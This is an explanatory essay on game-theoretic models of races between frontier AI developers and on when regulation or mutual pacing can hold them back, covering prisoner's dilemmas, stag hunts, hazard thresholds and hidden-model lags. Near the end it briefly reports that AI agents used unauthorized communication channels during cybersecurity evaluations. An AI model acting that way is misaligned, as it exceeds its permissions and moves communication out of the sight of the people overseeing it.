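# Can regulators and frontier AI developers reach a stable balance between oversight and capability?

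## What would a stable balance between regulators and AI developers be?

Frontier AI developers are the companies that train the most capable general AI models of their time, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Each new generation of models earns them more money and brings more ways of doing serious harm, from breaking into other people's software to helping someone build a weapon. Governments want the benefits without the harm, so they seek oversight, meaning the power of an outside body to see what a developer is doing, judge it, and require it to make changes or stop. A stable balance would be an arrangement that provides effective oversight, that no party gains by abandoning, and that survives errors, shocks and growing capability. The tools for analyzing whether such a balance can exist come mostly from game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on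 what others choose.

Developers want revenue and a lead over their rivals. They also have selfish reasons to want some safety, since a large enough disaster would end their profits and customers avoid products they distrust. *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019) argues that many AI companies would probably prefer a level of risk closer to what is best for society, but competition can push them to spend less on safety than they otherwise would.

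Regulators want fewer disasters, but governments also weigh the protection of citizens against innovation and competition with other countries, according to CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* (2026), a Washington think tank's comparison of frontier AI laws. Regulators are therefore tempted to be lenient when strict rules would reduce investment or threaten a national lead. Outside evaluators, the independent experts who test models for dangerous abilities, want access and credibility, and if the developer pays them, they also want the next contract. Lawmakers have not settled how far to rely on these evaluators. California and New York leave outside evaluation optional, while a bill that Illinois approved in 2026 makes it compulsory. Rival states want security and fear falling behind, and that fear affects what each government is willing to ask of its own companies.

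### Racing and pacing in one table

Two equally strong developers can each race, developing capability as fast as possible, or pace, holding capability growth to a rate that safety work can match. *A Prisoner’s Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025) models this choice for two countries, and the same arithmetic applies to two companies. Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, is AI that can replace human thinking in most economic and military tasks. The first to reach it receives a prize A, and the other receives a smaller prize B. Two pacers have even odds of being first, as do two racers, but a pacer against a racer wins with probability x, which is below one half. If either one races, both lose c, which represents the added risk of catastrophe.

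With the illustrative values A = 10, B = 2 and x = 1/4, two pacers can expect 6 each. If only one developer races, it expects 8 − c and the pacer expects 4 − c. If both race, they expect 6 − c each. The table gives these payoffs for a low shared cost and a higher one, with Developer 1's payoff first in each pair.

| | Developer 2 paces | Developer 2 races |
|---|---|---|
| Developer 1 paces | (6, 6) at c = 1; (6, 6) at c = 3 | (3, 7) at c = 1; (1, 5) at c = 3 |
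| Developer 1 races | (7, 3) at c = 1; (5, 1) at c = 3 | (5, 5) at c = 1; (3, 3) at c = 3 |

In an equilibrium, no party can gain by changing only its own choice. When c = 1, the only equilibrium is for both developers to race. If Developer 2 paces, Developer 1 gets 6 by pacing and 7 by racing. If Developer 2 races, Developer 1 gets 3 by pacing and 5 by racing. Racing is better for Developer 1 either way, and the same holds for Developer 2, so both race and each gets 5, although each would get 6 if both paced. This is a prisoner's dilemma, a game that the mathematicians Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher developed at the research organisation RAND in 1950.

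At c = 3, a developer whose rival paces now gets 6 from pacing and 5 from racing, so neither developer wants to be the first to race. If the rival races, racing is still better, yielding 3 rather than 1. Mutual pacing and mutual racing are therefore both equilibria, and both developers prefer mutual pacing. Game theorists call this a stag hunt, after hunters who can catch a stag together or a hare each on their own; a hunter who waits for the stag while the others chase hares goes hungry. As the philosopher Brian Skyrms writes in *The Stag Hunt*, the rational choice for one player depends on what that player believes the other will do.

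The two games call for different remedies. Promises don't help in the prisoner's dilemma, because each developer would break its word even if it were certain that the other would keep to the deal. Someone has to change the payoffs, and a regulator could do so by penalizing racing. At c = 1, a developer gains 1 by racing instead of pacing if the other developer paces, and 2 if the other races. The expected penalty is the fine multiplied by the chance of catching the offender. If it exceeds 2, pacing becomes the only equilibrium. If it is between 1 and 2, the prisoner's dilemma becomes a stag hunt, and the developers can still end up racing.

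In a stag hunt, assurance that the other side will show restraint may be enough. With the numbers above, a developer does better by pacing if it thinks the chance that its rival will pace is above 2/c. That threshold is two thirds when c = 3 and one fifth when c = 10, so developers need less trust in each other when the race is more dangerous. Katzke and Futerman (2025) use this logic in *The Manhattan Trap* to argue for an agreement between the United States and China. They argue that both states would find a race to superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability) so dangerous that even checks on compliance that are far from perfect could support restraint. In their example, the required confidence is about one in nine if the payoffs are read as the text describes them.

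Whether real developers face a prisoner's dilemma or a stag hunt is disputed. In the model of Abraham and colleagues, the game changes from the first to the second when c exceeds (1/2 − x)(A − B), the extra prize money that a lone racer can expect. *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, a 2026 post on the forum LessWrong, derives a similar threshold with a simpler calculation. It values a mutual pause at 0, winning at W and catastrophe at −D. A lone builder whose AI causes a catastrophe with probability p then expects (1 − p)W − pD. This is negative once p exceeds W/(W + D), which makes the game a stag hunt. The threshold is 10% if catastrophe is nine times as bad as winning is good, and 50% if the two are equally large. One reader objected that leaders who hope the technology will let them live far longer may value winning much more than the post assumes, which would raise the threshold.

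If the danger is great enough, holding back can also be the best choice even when the other side races. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) models two states that either pause or race, where a race carries a 15% risk of catastrophe. For equal states, a winner-takes-all prize and the paper's lower setting of technological uncertainty, its formulas make a mutual pause an equilibrium once catastrophe is about 1.6 times as bad as a safe win is good. At about 8.9 times, each state does better to pause even if the other races. This never happens in the RAND model, because it assumes that the full cost falls on everyone as soon as anyone races, so a second racer adds no danger. In Roussel and colleagues' model, the danger depends on how careful the winner was, so a cautious state that might still win reduces it.

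All of this assumes that both sides see the same risk. If one developer believes c is 1 and the other believes it is 3, the first will race whatever happens, and the second will race too if it knows this. Assurance therefore also has to provide a shared and well-founded view of the danger.

### Threats and repetition

A threat is credible if whoever makes it would still want to carry it out when the time came. The textbook chapter *Reputation and Repeated Games* illustrates the difficulty with a chain store that threatens a price war to keep competitors out of twenty towns. Once a competitor has opened, a price war would cost the chain more than sharing the town. The chain would not fight in the twentieth town, because there are no later competitors to deter. Fighting in the nineteenth therefore can't protect the twentieth, so the chain has no reason to fight there either, and so on back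 to the first. A regulator that threatens to shut down a model on which hospitals and ministries depend has the same problem, because the shutdown would also hurt the government and the developer knows it. A modest fine may well deter more, because the regulator would impose it without hesitation.

Repeated play can sustain restraint without any outside penalty. If the two developers play the c = 1 game repeatedly, each can follow a rule known as grim trigger, which is to pace until the other races and then race in every later round. Racing now gains 1 (7 instead of 6) but loses 1 in every later round (5 instead of 6), so pacing is worth it if the chance of another round is always at least one half. The end must stay uncertain. In a known last round both would race, so they would also race in the round before it, and so on back to the first, as in the chain-store game. Abraham and colleagues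 add that AGI arrives once and ends the game, a complication peculiar to AI. The closer the developers think they are to AGI, the less they have to lose in later rounds, so an understanding that held for years could fail shortly before AGI arrives.

### Three tests of stability

An arrangement between regulators and AI developers should count as stable if no party gains by leaving it, it survives mistakes and false alarms, and it holds as AI capability grows.

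An arrangement is stable only if no party, including the regulator, gains by departing from it. Even rules that every developer would obey are unstable if the government gains by waiving them whenever a foreign rival starts to catch up, or if an evaluator gains by passing a model that should fail.

An arrangement can be an equilibrium in theory and still collapse at the first false report of a breach. Under grim trigger, if monitoring wrongly signals a breach in 5% of rounds, the pacing deal has only about a 36% chance of lasting twenty rounds, even if nobody cheats. Oye (1985), in *Explaining Cooperation Under Anarchy*, counted the ability to tell cooperation from defection among the factors that determine whether states cooperate. Better monitoring instruments make such a collapse less likely, as do responses that start small and that the parties can reverse.

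Growth in capability changes the payoffs. If the gap between first and second prize triples while c stays at 3, the stag hunt in the table turns back into a prisoner's dilemma. Growth can also make cooperation easier. Root (2026), in *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, extends a model of the race to include dangers that build up over time, and finds that they could create conditions for cooperation. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, find a similar pattern for two companies when they vary the hazard, which is the chance per unit of time of a disaster, given that it has not happened yet. Only racing is an equilibrium at a low hazard, both racing and pacing are at a medium one, and only pacing is at a high one. An arrangement that suits today's models could therefore become harder or easier to keep, depending on whether the prize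 or the danger grows faster.

Stability alone does not make an arrangement good. Mutual racing is an equilibrium in both versions of the table, and false alarms barely affect it, since a report that a rival is racing changes nothing when everyone is already racing. Token oversight can be just as durable. A regulator might collect safety documents without checking them, while developers write good documents. Checking would draw the regulator into a difficult fight, and a developer that disclosed more than its competitors would give them an advantage, so neither side has reason to change. Fudenberg and Koh also cite critics who fear that government intervention would mainly protect the leading companies, and such an arrangement could last because those companies like it. A stable balance therefore has to include effective oversight as well as an absence of defectors.

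### Who is playing against whom

Arguments about AI races tend to conflate the relationships between developers, between regulators and developers, and between states. Abraham and colleagues assume that countries direct their companies' choices. The LessWrong post applies one argument to the United States and China and, in the same sentence, to Anthropic and OpenAI. Fudenberg and Koh model companies and suggest in a footnote that their results might also apply to the two countries. The same mathematics applies to companies and countries, but the available remedies differ.

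Two developers can make each other promises, but neither can order the other to stop, and the same is true of states. Jervis's *Cooperation under the Security Dilemma* (1978) starts from the fact that no institution can make and enforce international law, so a state that cooperates while others do not may bring disaster on itself. A regulator, by contrast, has legal authority over developers. Within its territory, a government can inspect, fine and prohibit, and it can impose a common rule that limits every developer at once. It may also choose not to use these powers. CSIS reports that in June 2026 the US government set up a purely voluntary scheme for testing models before release, but in the same month it issued an export control directive that barred anyone without US citizenship from using Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models.

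Two companies in California have a legislature above them that can change their payoffs, so a proof that two governments are stuck in a prisoner's dilemma does not show that the companies are too. A rule that works well in California also does not restrain anyone in Beijing. The relationships among companies and governments also affect each other. Gruetzemacher and colleagues (2024), in *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics*, observed simulated races between companies, between companies with state backing, and between states. Races strictly between companies emerged especially when governments gave developers broad freedom and ignored the risks. Governments are also divided internally. Roussel and colleagues concede that their model leaves out the contests inside each state, such as a ruling party's fight to win the next presidential election, which can pull policy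 away from the country's long-term interest.

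## Why do competing developers go faster than they would jointly choose?

Formal work on AI races starts from the model in *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), in which several teams compete to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a random capability between 0 and μ and chooses a safety level s between 0 and 1. The team with the highest capability minus safety finishes first, so precautions slow a team down. The winner's AI succeeds with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster. A disaster is worth 0 to everyone. A success is worth 1 to the winner and 1 − e to the others, where e measures the enmity between teams. At e = 0 a team doesn't care who wins, and at e = 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

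Suppose no team knows its own capability or any other team's. A team that lowers its safety by a small amount ε raises its chance of winning by ε/μ, and winning is worth s × e more than losing, where s is the teams' safety level and e is their enmity. The cut also adds ε to the risk of disaster, but only in the cases where the team would have won anyway, which is one in n for n equal teams. The expected gain and loss are equal when s = μ/(en). Safety falls as teams join, because each team is less likely to win and so its own caution is less likely to matter. It also falls with enmity, because losing is worse. It rises with μ, because capability then matters more to who wins and a team gains less by lowering its safety.

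Knowing more about capabilities usually makes things worse. With μ = 2, the model's formulas give these chances of disaster:

| What each team knows | 2 teams, e = 1 | 5 teams, e = 1 | 2 teams, e = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No capabilities, not even its own | 0% | 60% | 0% |
| Only its own capability | 33% | 67% | 19% |
| Every team's capability | 42% | 67% | 23% |

A team that knows it is weak has a reason to gamble by skipping safety precautions. If all capabilities are public, the leader can take only the precautions its lead allows, so a leader with a close rival drops nearly all of them. Extra teams generally add to the danger, but they can reduce it when teams know only their own capability and skill matters a great deal. In that case only weak teams gamble, and a weak team is less likely to win a crowded race. At μ = 4 and e = 0.5, going from two teams to five lowers the risk from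 4.7% to 4.0%.

The finding about information also doesn't hold in every case. *Information Hazards in Races for Advanced Artificial Intelligence* identifies two opposing effects of revealing rivals' capabilities. Developers who learn that they are far apart may compete less, while those who learn that they are close may cut corners. A regulator that publishes test results also shows developers how close they are, so whether publishing helps depends on the gap between them.

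### Racing for a prize of negative value

Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, model firms that each divide a limited budget between speed and safety. Spending on speed improves a firm's chance of reaching AGI first. Spending on safety lowers the risk of existential catastrophe but delays AGI's arrival. When the same total resources are split among more firms, the firms spend a larger share on speed. AGI then arrives sooner and is more likely to cause a catastrophe when it does.

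In the model, the expected value of achieving AGI, for the firm that does so, also turns from positive to negative once the number of firms passes a critical level, yet the firms still race. Dziuda explains in an article from the University of Chicago's Harris School of Public Policy (2026) that a catastrophe would hit a firm whether or not it had taken part, so it may as well take part and hope to win. Suppose, for illustration, that a safe win is worth 10 to the winner and nothing to the others, that doom costs every firm 20, and that any winner causes doom with probability 40%. The winner's expected payoff is 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 20 = −2, while a losing firm's is −0.4 × 20 = −8. Every firm would prefer that nobody built AGI, which is worth 0, but if someone is going to build it, each would rather be the builder.

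This would explain why the heads of AI companies warn about the technology while investing billions in it. It also gives them a selfish reason to ask for regulation, since a limit on everyone would relieve each firm of the pressure to keep up.

In this model, giving each firm more resources always brings AGI closer, but the effect on the risk of doom depends on the number of firms. Below a critical number, firms can use the extra money or computing power for more safety work as well as faster development, and the risk falls. Above that number, the risk rises. If the critical number is between three and ten, a cap on computing power could therefore raise the risk in an industry of two or three developers and lower it in an industry of ten. The model doesn't establish whether today's industry is above or below the critical number.

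### The prize and the ignored hazard

Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, tries to separate the reasons developers race and estimate how much each matters. The model covers a takeoff period, which begins when AI can automate machine learning engineering and ends when it surpasses human scientists in every field. Three developers each choose what share of their computing power to spend on making models more capable. A fixed 5% goes to safety research and the rest to serving customers. The hazard rises with capability, but accumulated knowledge from safety research reduces it. A slower developer therefore knows more about safety when it reaches each level of capability, but it also spends longer at that level. With Gan's numbers, the first effect is larger, so delay reduces risk.

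Gan uses "the value of a month" to mean the cumulative hazard that one more month of delay would avoid. This value is high when developers are going fast and low when they are already slow. A developer slows down until the value falls so low that further delay isn't worth it to that developer.

If the three developers chose one pace together, the only cost of delay would be receiving their profits later, which Gan sets at 0.25% a month. The prize for commercial leadership wouldn't matter, because one of them would get it at any common pace. They would slow down until another month of delay removed only 0.25% of hazard.

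A developer choosing alone has two further reasons to hurry. A catastrophe at one company destroys what all three stand to gain, but each counts only its own loss, a third of the total. That triples the hurdle for accepting a delay, from 0.25% to 0.75%. Then there is the contest for the prize. In the model, a one-year head start multiplies a developer's odds against a rival by 2.5, and the wish for a head start adds another 7.5 points. For N developers the whole hurdle is

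V = r + (N − 1)r + κ(N − 1)π

where V is the value of a month, r is the monthly discount rate, κ measures how much a head start improves the odds, and π is the prize's share of everything the industry stands to gain. With N = 3, r = 0.25%, κ = 0.075 and π = 0.5, it comes to about 8.3% a month, 33 times the hurdle for a joint decision.

| Situation | Compute spent on capability | Takeoff period | Chance of catastrophe |
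|---|---|---|---|
| Three developers race | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Each counts all the hazard it adds, contest remains | 3.1% | about 37 months | 33% |
| No contest, each still ignores part of the hazard | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
| Common rule | 0.06% | 69 months | 5.8% |
| Common rule that may add at most 12 months | 7.7% | 30 months | 47% |

The common rule here is the single pace that maximizes the developers' own profits. It ignores the interests of customers, who would wait longer for better models, and of everyone else a catastrophe would harm. Even so, it nearly halts capability research. Takeoff finishes within six years only because the supply of compute doubles every six months.

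The contest's share of the excess risk depends on whether one removes it before or after the other cause, developers' failure to count all the hazard they add. Removing the contest first lowers the risk from 75% to 12%, which closes 91% of the gap between racing and the common rule. If developers first start counting all the hazard, the risk falls to 33%, and removing the contest then closes the remaining 39% of the gap. The contest's average share across the two orders is 65%. The shares differ so much because the causes multiply each other. A developer that counts a third of the hazard in effect gives triple weight to every private gain from speed, including the prize. If racing carries a 25% risk instead of 75%, the contest's average share drops to 44%, and the ignored hazard becomes the larger cause.

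Adding developers speeds up the race in this model as well. Two developers spend 11% of their compute on capability and run a 53% risk, while four spend the maximum of 95% and run an 81% risk. Gan assumes here that the industry's total hazard at a given pace doesn't depend on the number of developers. If each new developer adds its own hazard, individual developers may slow down as others enter, though total risk still rises in the cases Gan calculated.

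These numbers describe a scenario and are not forecasts. The paper is an unreviewed preprint by a single author. Gan used Anthropic's Claude to derive and check the algebra and to write the simulation code, and reports having checked all the output. The 18 months and the 75% are judgments from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Gan also assumed that racing developers spend 50% of their compute on capability, then adjusted the strength of the contest until they did. The result therefore shows how strong a contest would have to be to explain such a fast race if the other assumptions hold, but it can't show that a contest this strong exists.

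Some of those assumptions matter a great deal. If the risk at full speed is below about 11.8%, impatience and the ignored hazard push developers past 50% even without a contest. Gan cites surveys of AI researchers that give median risks of 5 to 10%, but those estimates don't assume a takeoff at full speed, so they should be lower than the model's. Delay helps only if safety knowledge grows in the meantime. Otherwise, neither racing developers nor those under a common rule would slow down at all, because delay would only lengthen everyone's exposure.

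### Restraint, publication and audits

One developer's restraint reduces risk far less than a rule for all. If a single developer cuts its capability research to the 0.06% that the common rule would set, its two rivals only cut theirs from 50% to 35%. The risk falls to 57%, which achieves about 27% of the reduction that the rule would bring. A joint promise wouldn't hold either because, as in the prisoner's dilemma, each developer would gain by breaking it while the others kept it.

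In Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues' model, a firm that convincingly commits to caution causes its competitors to slow down too, and all of them can end up better off. In Gan's model, a small act of restraint slows rivals if the prize is more than N(N − 2) times what a developer keeps if it survives but doesn't win, where N is the number of developers, and speeds them up if the prize is less than that. The multiple is three for three developers and eight for four, so restraint is more likely to make rivals speed up in a larger industry. Gan's baseline is exactly at this threshold, where a large act of restraint still slows rivals somewhat.

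If every developer published its capability findings immediately, all of them would work from the same frontier and none could get ahead. Each developer's research would also raise the hazard at every company, including its own, so it would bear the full hazard it added. With both reasons to hurry gone, developers would choose the pace of the common rule without anyone imposing it. This is consistent with Armstrong and colleagues' argument that a leader becomes reckless when it knows a rival is close behind, because a leader whose rivals already have all its discoveries has no lead to defend. Real publication falls well short of this ideal, as Gan acknowledges. Releases come late, companies keep some work private, and foreign rivals can read the results too.

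Gan also applies the model to the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement on safety controls and audits that six companies signed in September 2026. The accord doesn't limit speed, so in the model it doesn't slow the race, but it could still reduce risk by getting developers to do more safety work. If all three developers in the model raised the safety share of their compute from 5% to 25%, the risk would fall from 75% to 53.6%. They would also respond by racing harder, putting all of the remaining 75% of their compute into capability. Under a common rule, the same safety share would bring the risk to 4.1%. If audits instead made safety research more productive, faster racing would cancel between 26% and 34% of the benefit. Gan doesn't model how well the audits themselves would work.

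### Do unsafe releases already cost enough?

Sceptics reply that the risk of losing customers and reputation over an unsafe product should already discourage a race to the bottom. Abraham and colleagues concede that small accidents could cause a public backlash that stalls AI development and shrinks the advantage of being first. Their model leaves out this effect. In the unpublished paper *AI races*, Ord argues that companies are unlikely to end up with very low levels of safety because they have better options, such as agreeing to publish safety research or drawing lots to decide who leaves the race.

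A second version of the RAND model helps to show when the sceptics could be right. Its two players, whether countries or developers, earn returns from ordinary AI products in every round until AGI arrives. Let C be what each earns per round if both pace, F what a lone racer earns, and p the chance that AGI does not arrive in a given round. If the players choose one strategy and stick to it, mutual pacing is an equilibrium when

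C − F > ((1 − p)/p) × ((1/2 − x)(A − B) − c)

In the prisoner's dilemma of the previous section, with A = 10, B = 2, x = 1/4 and c = 1, the last bracket equals 1. If AGI has a 10% chance of arriving in each round, developers can keep pacing as long as caution earns them at least about 0.11 more per round than racing would. At a 50% chance, caution has to earn them more than 1 extra per round, and at 80%, more than 4. Customers who punish carelessness could therefore restrain developers while AGI looks distant, but not when it looks close.

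Choi, Jeon and Menicucci (2026), in *AI Safety and Competition*, include the cost of an unsafe release in their model. Two firms can each release a product now or test it first and release it later. A safe product earns a profit of 1 per period for a firm that has the market to itself, and an unsafe one costs its maker a penalty. Suppose both products share the same 10% chance of being unsafe, the penalty is 10, and a test always reveals any flaw. Each firm can expect 0.45 if both wait and 0.40 if both release at once, so both are better off waiting. But if a firm that goes first keeps 75% of the market, a firm that releases alone can expect 0.575, and the firm that waits can expect 0.225. Each firm then does better by releasing early, whatever the other does, despite the penalty.

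The penalty would have to exceed 13.5 to make waiting the only equilibrium. A weaker first-mover advantage would also reduce the pressure to race. If the early firm kept only 60% of the market, each firm would release early only if it expected the other to, which the paper calls a race driven by the fear of missing out. At 55%, neither would release early. The sceptics are therefore right that commercial losses can prevent a race, but only if the losses are large compared with the reward for going first. A firm may still release early even when doing so loses money on average.

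Competition can also make firms wait too long. If their products are likely to share the same flaws and testing is unreliable, each firm may hope to learn from the other's release without taking the risk itself. One or both may then hold back even when releasing together would have been more profitable for the pair. Choi and colleagues find that, for a given first-mover advantage, firms race to the bottom when the product is less likely to be unsafe, wait too long when the risk is higher, and stay out whether they compete or cooperate when it is higher still. They assume that a firm can stop the harm by withdrawing an unsafe product, which is more plausible for a faulty assistant than for an AI that has escaped control.

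Ordinary commercial penalties are weakest for the worst disasters. A company that has an accident loses customers to safer competitors, but a catastrophe that ruins every company leaves the careful ones no better off than the careless. *The Suicide Region* (2025) concludes that the race stops only if developers themselves bear the losses from ruin, and derives the private liability needed to make waiting worthwhile again.

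## When can developers hold back without a regulator?

In most models of AI races, each developer chooses a speed or a level of safety once and can't react to what its rivals do. Real developers watch each other, and some of their leaders say they would slow down if everyone did. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, said at the World Economic Forum in January 2026 that he thought he would advocate a pause if he knew every competitor would join. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, agreed, but added that "it's very hard to have an enforceable agreement". Fudenberg and Koh (2026) start from this exchange in *Racing to Ruin*. In their later paper, *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, they work out when profit-seeking firms could slow down together without a government forcing them to.

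### Two firms and a moving threshold

In the later model, two firms each choose a development speed from 0 to 1 at every moment. A firm at speed 1 is racing, and one at speed 0 has paused but can restart at any time. A firm's capability is the total of its past speeds. A safety threshold, which represents the state of safety research or of society's preparations, rises at a constant speed g between 0 and 1. There is no danger while the more capable firm is at or below the threshold. Once it goes above, a disaster can strike at any time and permanently end both firms' profits. Pausing doesn't remove this hazard until the threshold reaches the leading firm's capability. Firms that pace therefore advance at speed g, exactly on the threshold.

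A firm earns profit at the rate e^(αA − βB), where A is its own capability and B is its rival's. Profit rises with the firm's own capability at rate α and falls with its rival's at rate β. Fudenberg and Koh assume α is larger than β, so both firms earn more when they advance together. Firms discount future profits at rate r.

Take α = 2, β = 1, r = 3 and g = 1/2, with a constant hazard of 0.9 per unit of time anywhere above the threshold. If both firms pace forever, their profits grow at g(α − β) = 0.5. Relative to the rate at which it earns profit now, each firm's future is then worth 1/(3 − 0.5) = 0.40. If both race, profits grow at 1, but the hazard acts like extra discounting, and the future is worth 1/(3 − 1 + 0.9) = 0.345. Both firms would rather pace. The trouble shows up if neither can ever change its speed. These are a firm's payoffs in that case:

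| | Rival paces | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Firm paces | 0.400 | 0.256 |
| Firm races | 0.417 | 0.345 |

Two firms choosing whether to race or hold back face a prisoner's dilemma, since each does better by racing whatever its rival does. They can escape it only because each sees what the other is doing and can respond.

### The hazard cutoffs

The main theorem concerns Markov equilibria, in which each firm's speed depends only on the current positions of the two firms and the threshold, and at any position neither firm can gain by changing its strategy. The result depends on the effective hazard. If the hazard grows as firms move further above the threshold, the effective hazard is the constant hazard that would give racing the same value. In the worked case, the hazard is constant at 0.9, so the effective hazard is also 0.9.

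- If the effective hazard is below (1 − g)(α − β), racing is an equilibrium, and no Markov equilibrium has two tied firms pacing on the threshold forever.
- If it lies between (1 − g)(α − β) and (1 − g)α, racing and pacing are both equilibria.
- If it is above (1 − g)α, pacing is an equilibrium, and racing from every position no longer is.

The cutoffs in the worked case are 0.5 and 1.0, so the two firms could end up either pacing or racing.

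With a constant hazard, each cutoff is the profit growth a firm gives up by slowing down. When both firms pace, each loses (1 − g)α because its own capability grows more slowly, but regains (1 − g)β because its rival's does too. Pacing together is worthwhile if the hazard it removes is larger than the difference, (1 − g)(α − β). A leader that slows down while its rival keeps racing loses the full (1 − g)α. If the hazard is larger than even that, a leader on the threshold prefers to slow down for a while whatever its rival does.

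Faster safety progress lowers both cutoffs, because firms that pace then give up less growth. With a hazard of 0.9, pacing becomes possible once g reaches 0.1, and racing from every position stops being an equilibrium once g exceeds 0.55. Faster safety progress is less dependable at ruling out racing than at making pacing possible. Fudenberg and Koh find that if the hazard is zero at the threshold and rises in proportion to the distance above it, racing can remain an equilibrium even when safety advances almost as fast as capability.

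Pacing also depends on where the firms start. In the pacing equilibrium, a firm that is behind races until it catches up, which adds no danger as long as the leader stays on the threshold. In the worked case, waiting is worthwhile for the leader only if its capability lead is below about 0.29; with a larger lead, it would rather race forever. At that cutoff, the leader earns roughly 2.4 times as much as its rival.

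Firms can also wait too long to hold back. Two tied firms that have raced beyond the threshold for more than about 0.12 units of time would rather continue than pause, because the hazard would persist during the pause while their profits stopped growing. An industry already well ahead of its safety research may therefore be unable to hold back, even if the same firms could have done so earlier.

### Why one firm can't do it alone

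Even when a pacing equilibrium exists, a firm can't necessarily bring it about by slowing down. If two firms are tied on the threshold and one paces while the other races, the racer pushes the frontier into danger just as fast as before. The firm that paces gives up profit without becoming any safer, and it gets 0.256 instead of 0.345.

A firm with a small lead has more influence because it controls the frontier until its rival catches up. Suppose it is on the threshold with a lead of 0.1. If it paces, it has 0.2 units of time without danger before the rival draws level. If both firms then pace, the leader's choice to pace first is worth 0.370, compared with 0.345 for racing from the start. If the rival keeps racing and the leader has to resume racing, pacing first is worth only 0.340. The leader's best choice depends on what it expects the rival to do after catching up, and the theorem doesn't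 determine what firms will expect.

In *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a public statement, 1,171 employees of frontier AI companies write that each company is under intense competitive pressure "not to unilaterally slow" and that the world lacks the tools to pace the whole frontier. Such statements may help shift expectations towards restraint. But promises are easy to make, and a firm that can hide its progress also gains from persuading its rival to slow down.

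### The threat of renewed racing

If firms can remember the past as well as observe the present, they can use the grim trigger to support pacing. Fudenberg and Koh prove that when the hazard never exceeds (1 − g)α, this threat can sustain permanent pacing if and only if each firm values pacing at least as much as mutual racing at every point. The result holds for a wide range of profit functions. Below the lower cutoff, the threat fails because each firm prefers the punishment to the agreement.

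A firm can credibly threaten to race if its rival does, because racing is then its own best response. A chain store's threat of a price war is different, because the store would never want to fight one. Above the upper cutoff, racing may no longer be the best response, but the firms don't need the threat there because each has enough to lose from the danger itself to hold back.

The punishment for breaking the agreement is a renewed race, which the agreement exists to prevent. At a hazard of 0.9, that race has a 59% chance of ending in disaster within one unit of time, and it eventually ends that way unless something outside the model stops it. The firms accept this risk, but it also falls on people who haven't agreed to it. The basic model leaves out false alarms, which call for a milder first response. The formulas leave little time for one, because after 0.12 units of racing the firms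 no longer want to return to the agreement.

Cooperation between firms isn't always safe, either. If r plus the hazard is less than α, which it isn't in the worked case, Fudenberg and Koh find an equilibrium in the middle range that both firms prefer to pacing. The firms take turns developing past the threshold, and each tolerates the other's risky turn so that it can take its own. Two developers left to find the most profitable arrangement might settle on something like this.

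### Hidden models

Developers use their newest models internally before releasing them, so rivals see progress late. Fudenberg and Koh add a fixed lag L between building a model and deploying it. Until deployment, the model is invisible to the rival and produces neither profit nor danger. If a firm secretly starts racing, its rival notices only when the first faster model comes out. The rival's own faster models then take another L to reach the market. By that time the firm that cheated has a lead of (1 − g)L, which it keeps.

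Racing against a rival that reacts after this lag is worth B(L), which in the worked case is 0.417 − 0.072e^(−2.4L). With no lag this comes to 0.345, the value of mutual racing. With an endless lag it is 0.417, the payoff from racing against a firm that never responds. Pacing is worth 0.40, so cheating starts to pay when the lag exceeds about 0.61. The same calculation for other constant hazards gives:

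| Hazard | Value of mutual racing | Longest lag at which pacing holds | Cheat's extra profit just before its rival's faster models arrive |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.400 | none | none |
| 0.6 | 0.385 | 0.09 | 9% |
| 0.7 | 0.370 | 0.20 | 22% |
| 0.8 | 0.357 | 0.35 | 42% |
| 0.9 | 0.345 | 0.61 | 84% |
| 1.0 | 0.333 | any lag | no limit |

The last column compares a cheating firm's profit with what it would have earned by pacing, at the longest lag the agreement can survive. This comparison is a better guide than the lag itself because the unit of time is arbitrary. If the unit is a year, a lag of 0.61 is about seven months, but firms with r = 3 would value profit a year away at only 5% of profit today. If the unit is ten years, the firms are more patient and the lag is about six years. Whatever the unit, a firm that cheats at a hazard of 0.9 and a lag of 0.61 has a 42% risk of disaster before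 its rival's faster models arrive.

The table also shows that firms need the quickest information when the danger is moderate. Just above the lower cutoff, pacing is only slightly better than racing, so even a short head start is enough to tempt a firm to race. At or above the upper cutoff, firms can sustain pacing at any lag, even though they can't see each other's current work. But pacing isn't certain there, because in this version of the model mutual racing is also an equilibrium at every lag and every level of hazard.

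Fudenberg and Koh conclude that firms can benefit from committing to reveal internal progress before deployment. They suggest that an evaluator working inside the company, such as the research organization METR, could shorten or remove the lag before a rival learns of that progress. Business Standard's *From AI race to AI brakes* reports that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, has accepted Amodei's proposal to give independent evaluators employee-like access. Deterring a secret race, though, depends less on what the evaluators see than on how soon the rival hears of it, and an evaluator who reports only to the company's own board does not shorten that lag.

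The assumption that a hidden model is harmless until deployment is doubtful. According to Business Standard, OpenAI disclosed in July 2026 that AI agents had used unauthorized communication channels during cybersecurity evaluations. If internal models are dangerous from the start, a developer that races in secret takes on risk before it earns anything, which makes cheating less attractive. But a disaster could then happen before its rival learns of the cheating.

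### When information helps and when it hurts

All this seems to contradict the models in which developers become more reckless when they learn how close their rivals are. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2024), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, find that openness about capabilities can raise or lower the risk, depending on how decisive the race is. They adapt Armstrong and colleagues' model to two states and let luck influence who wins. Decisiveness, m, measures how reliably the better performer wins. With a performance lead of 0.1, a state wins about 55% of the time at m = 2 and 65% at m = 6.

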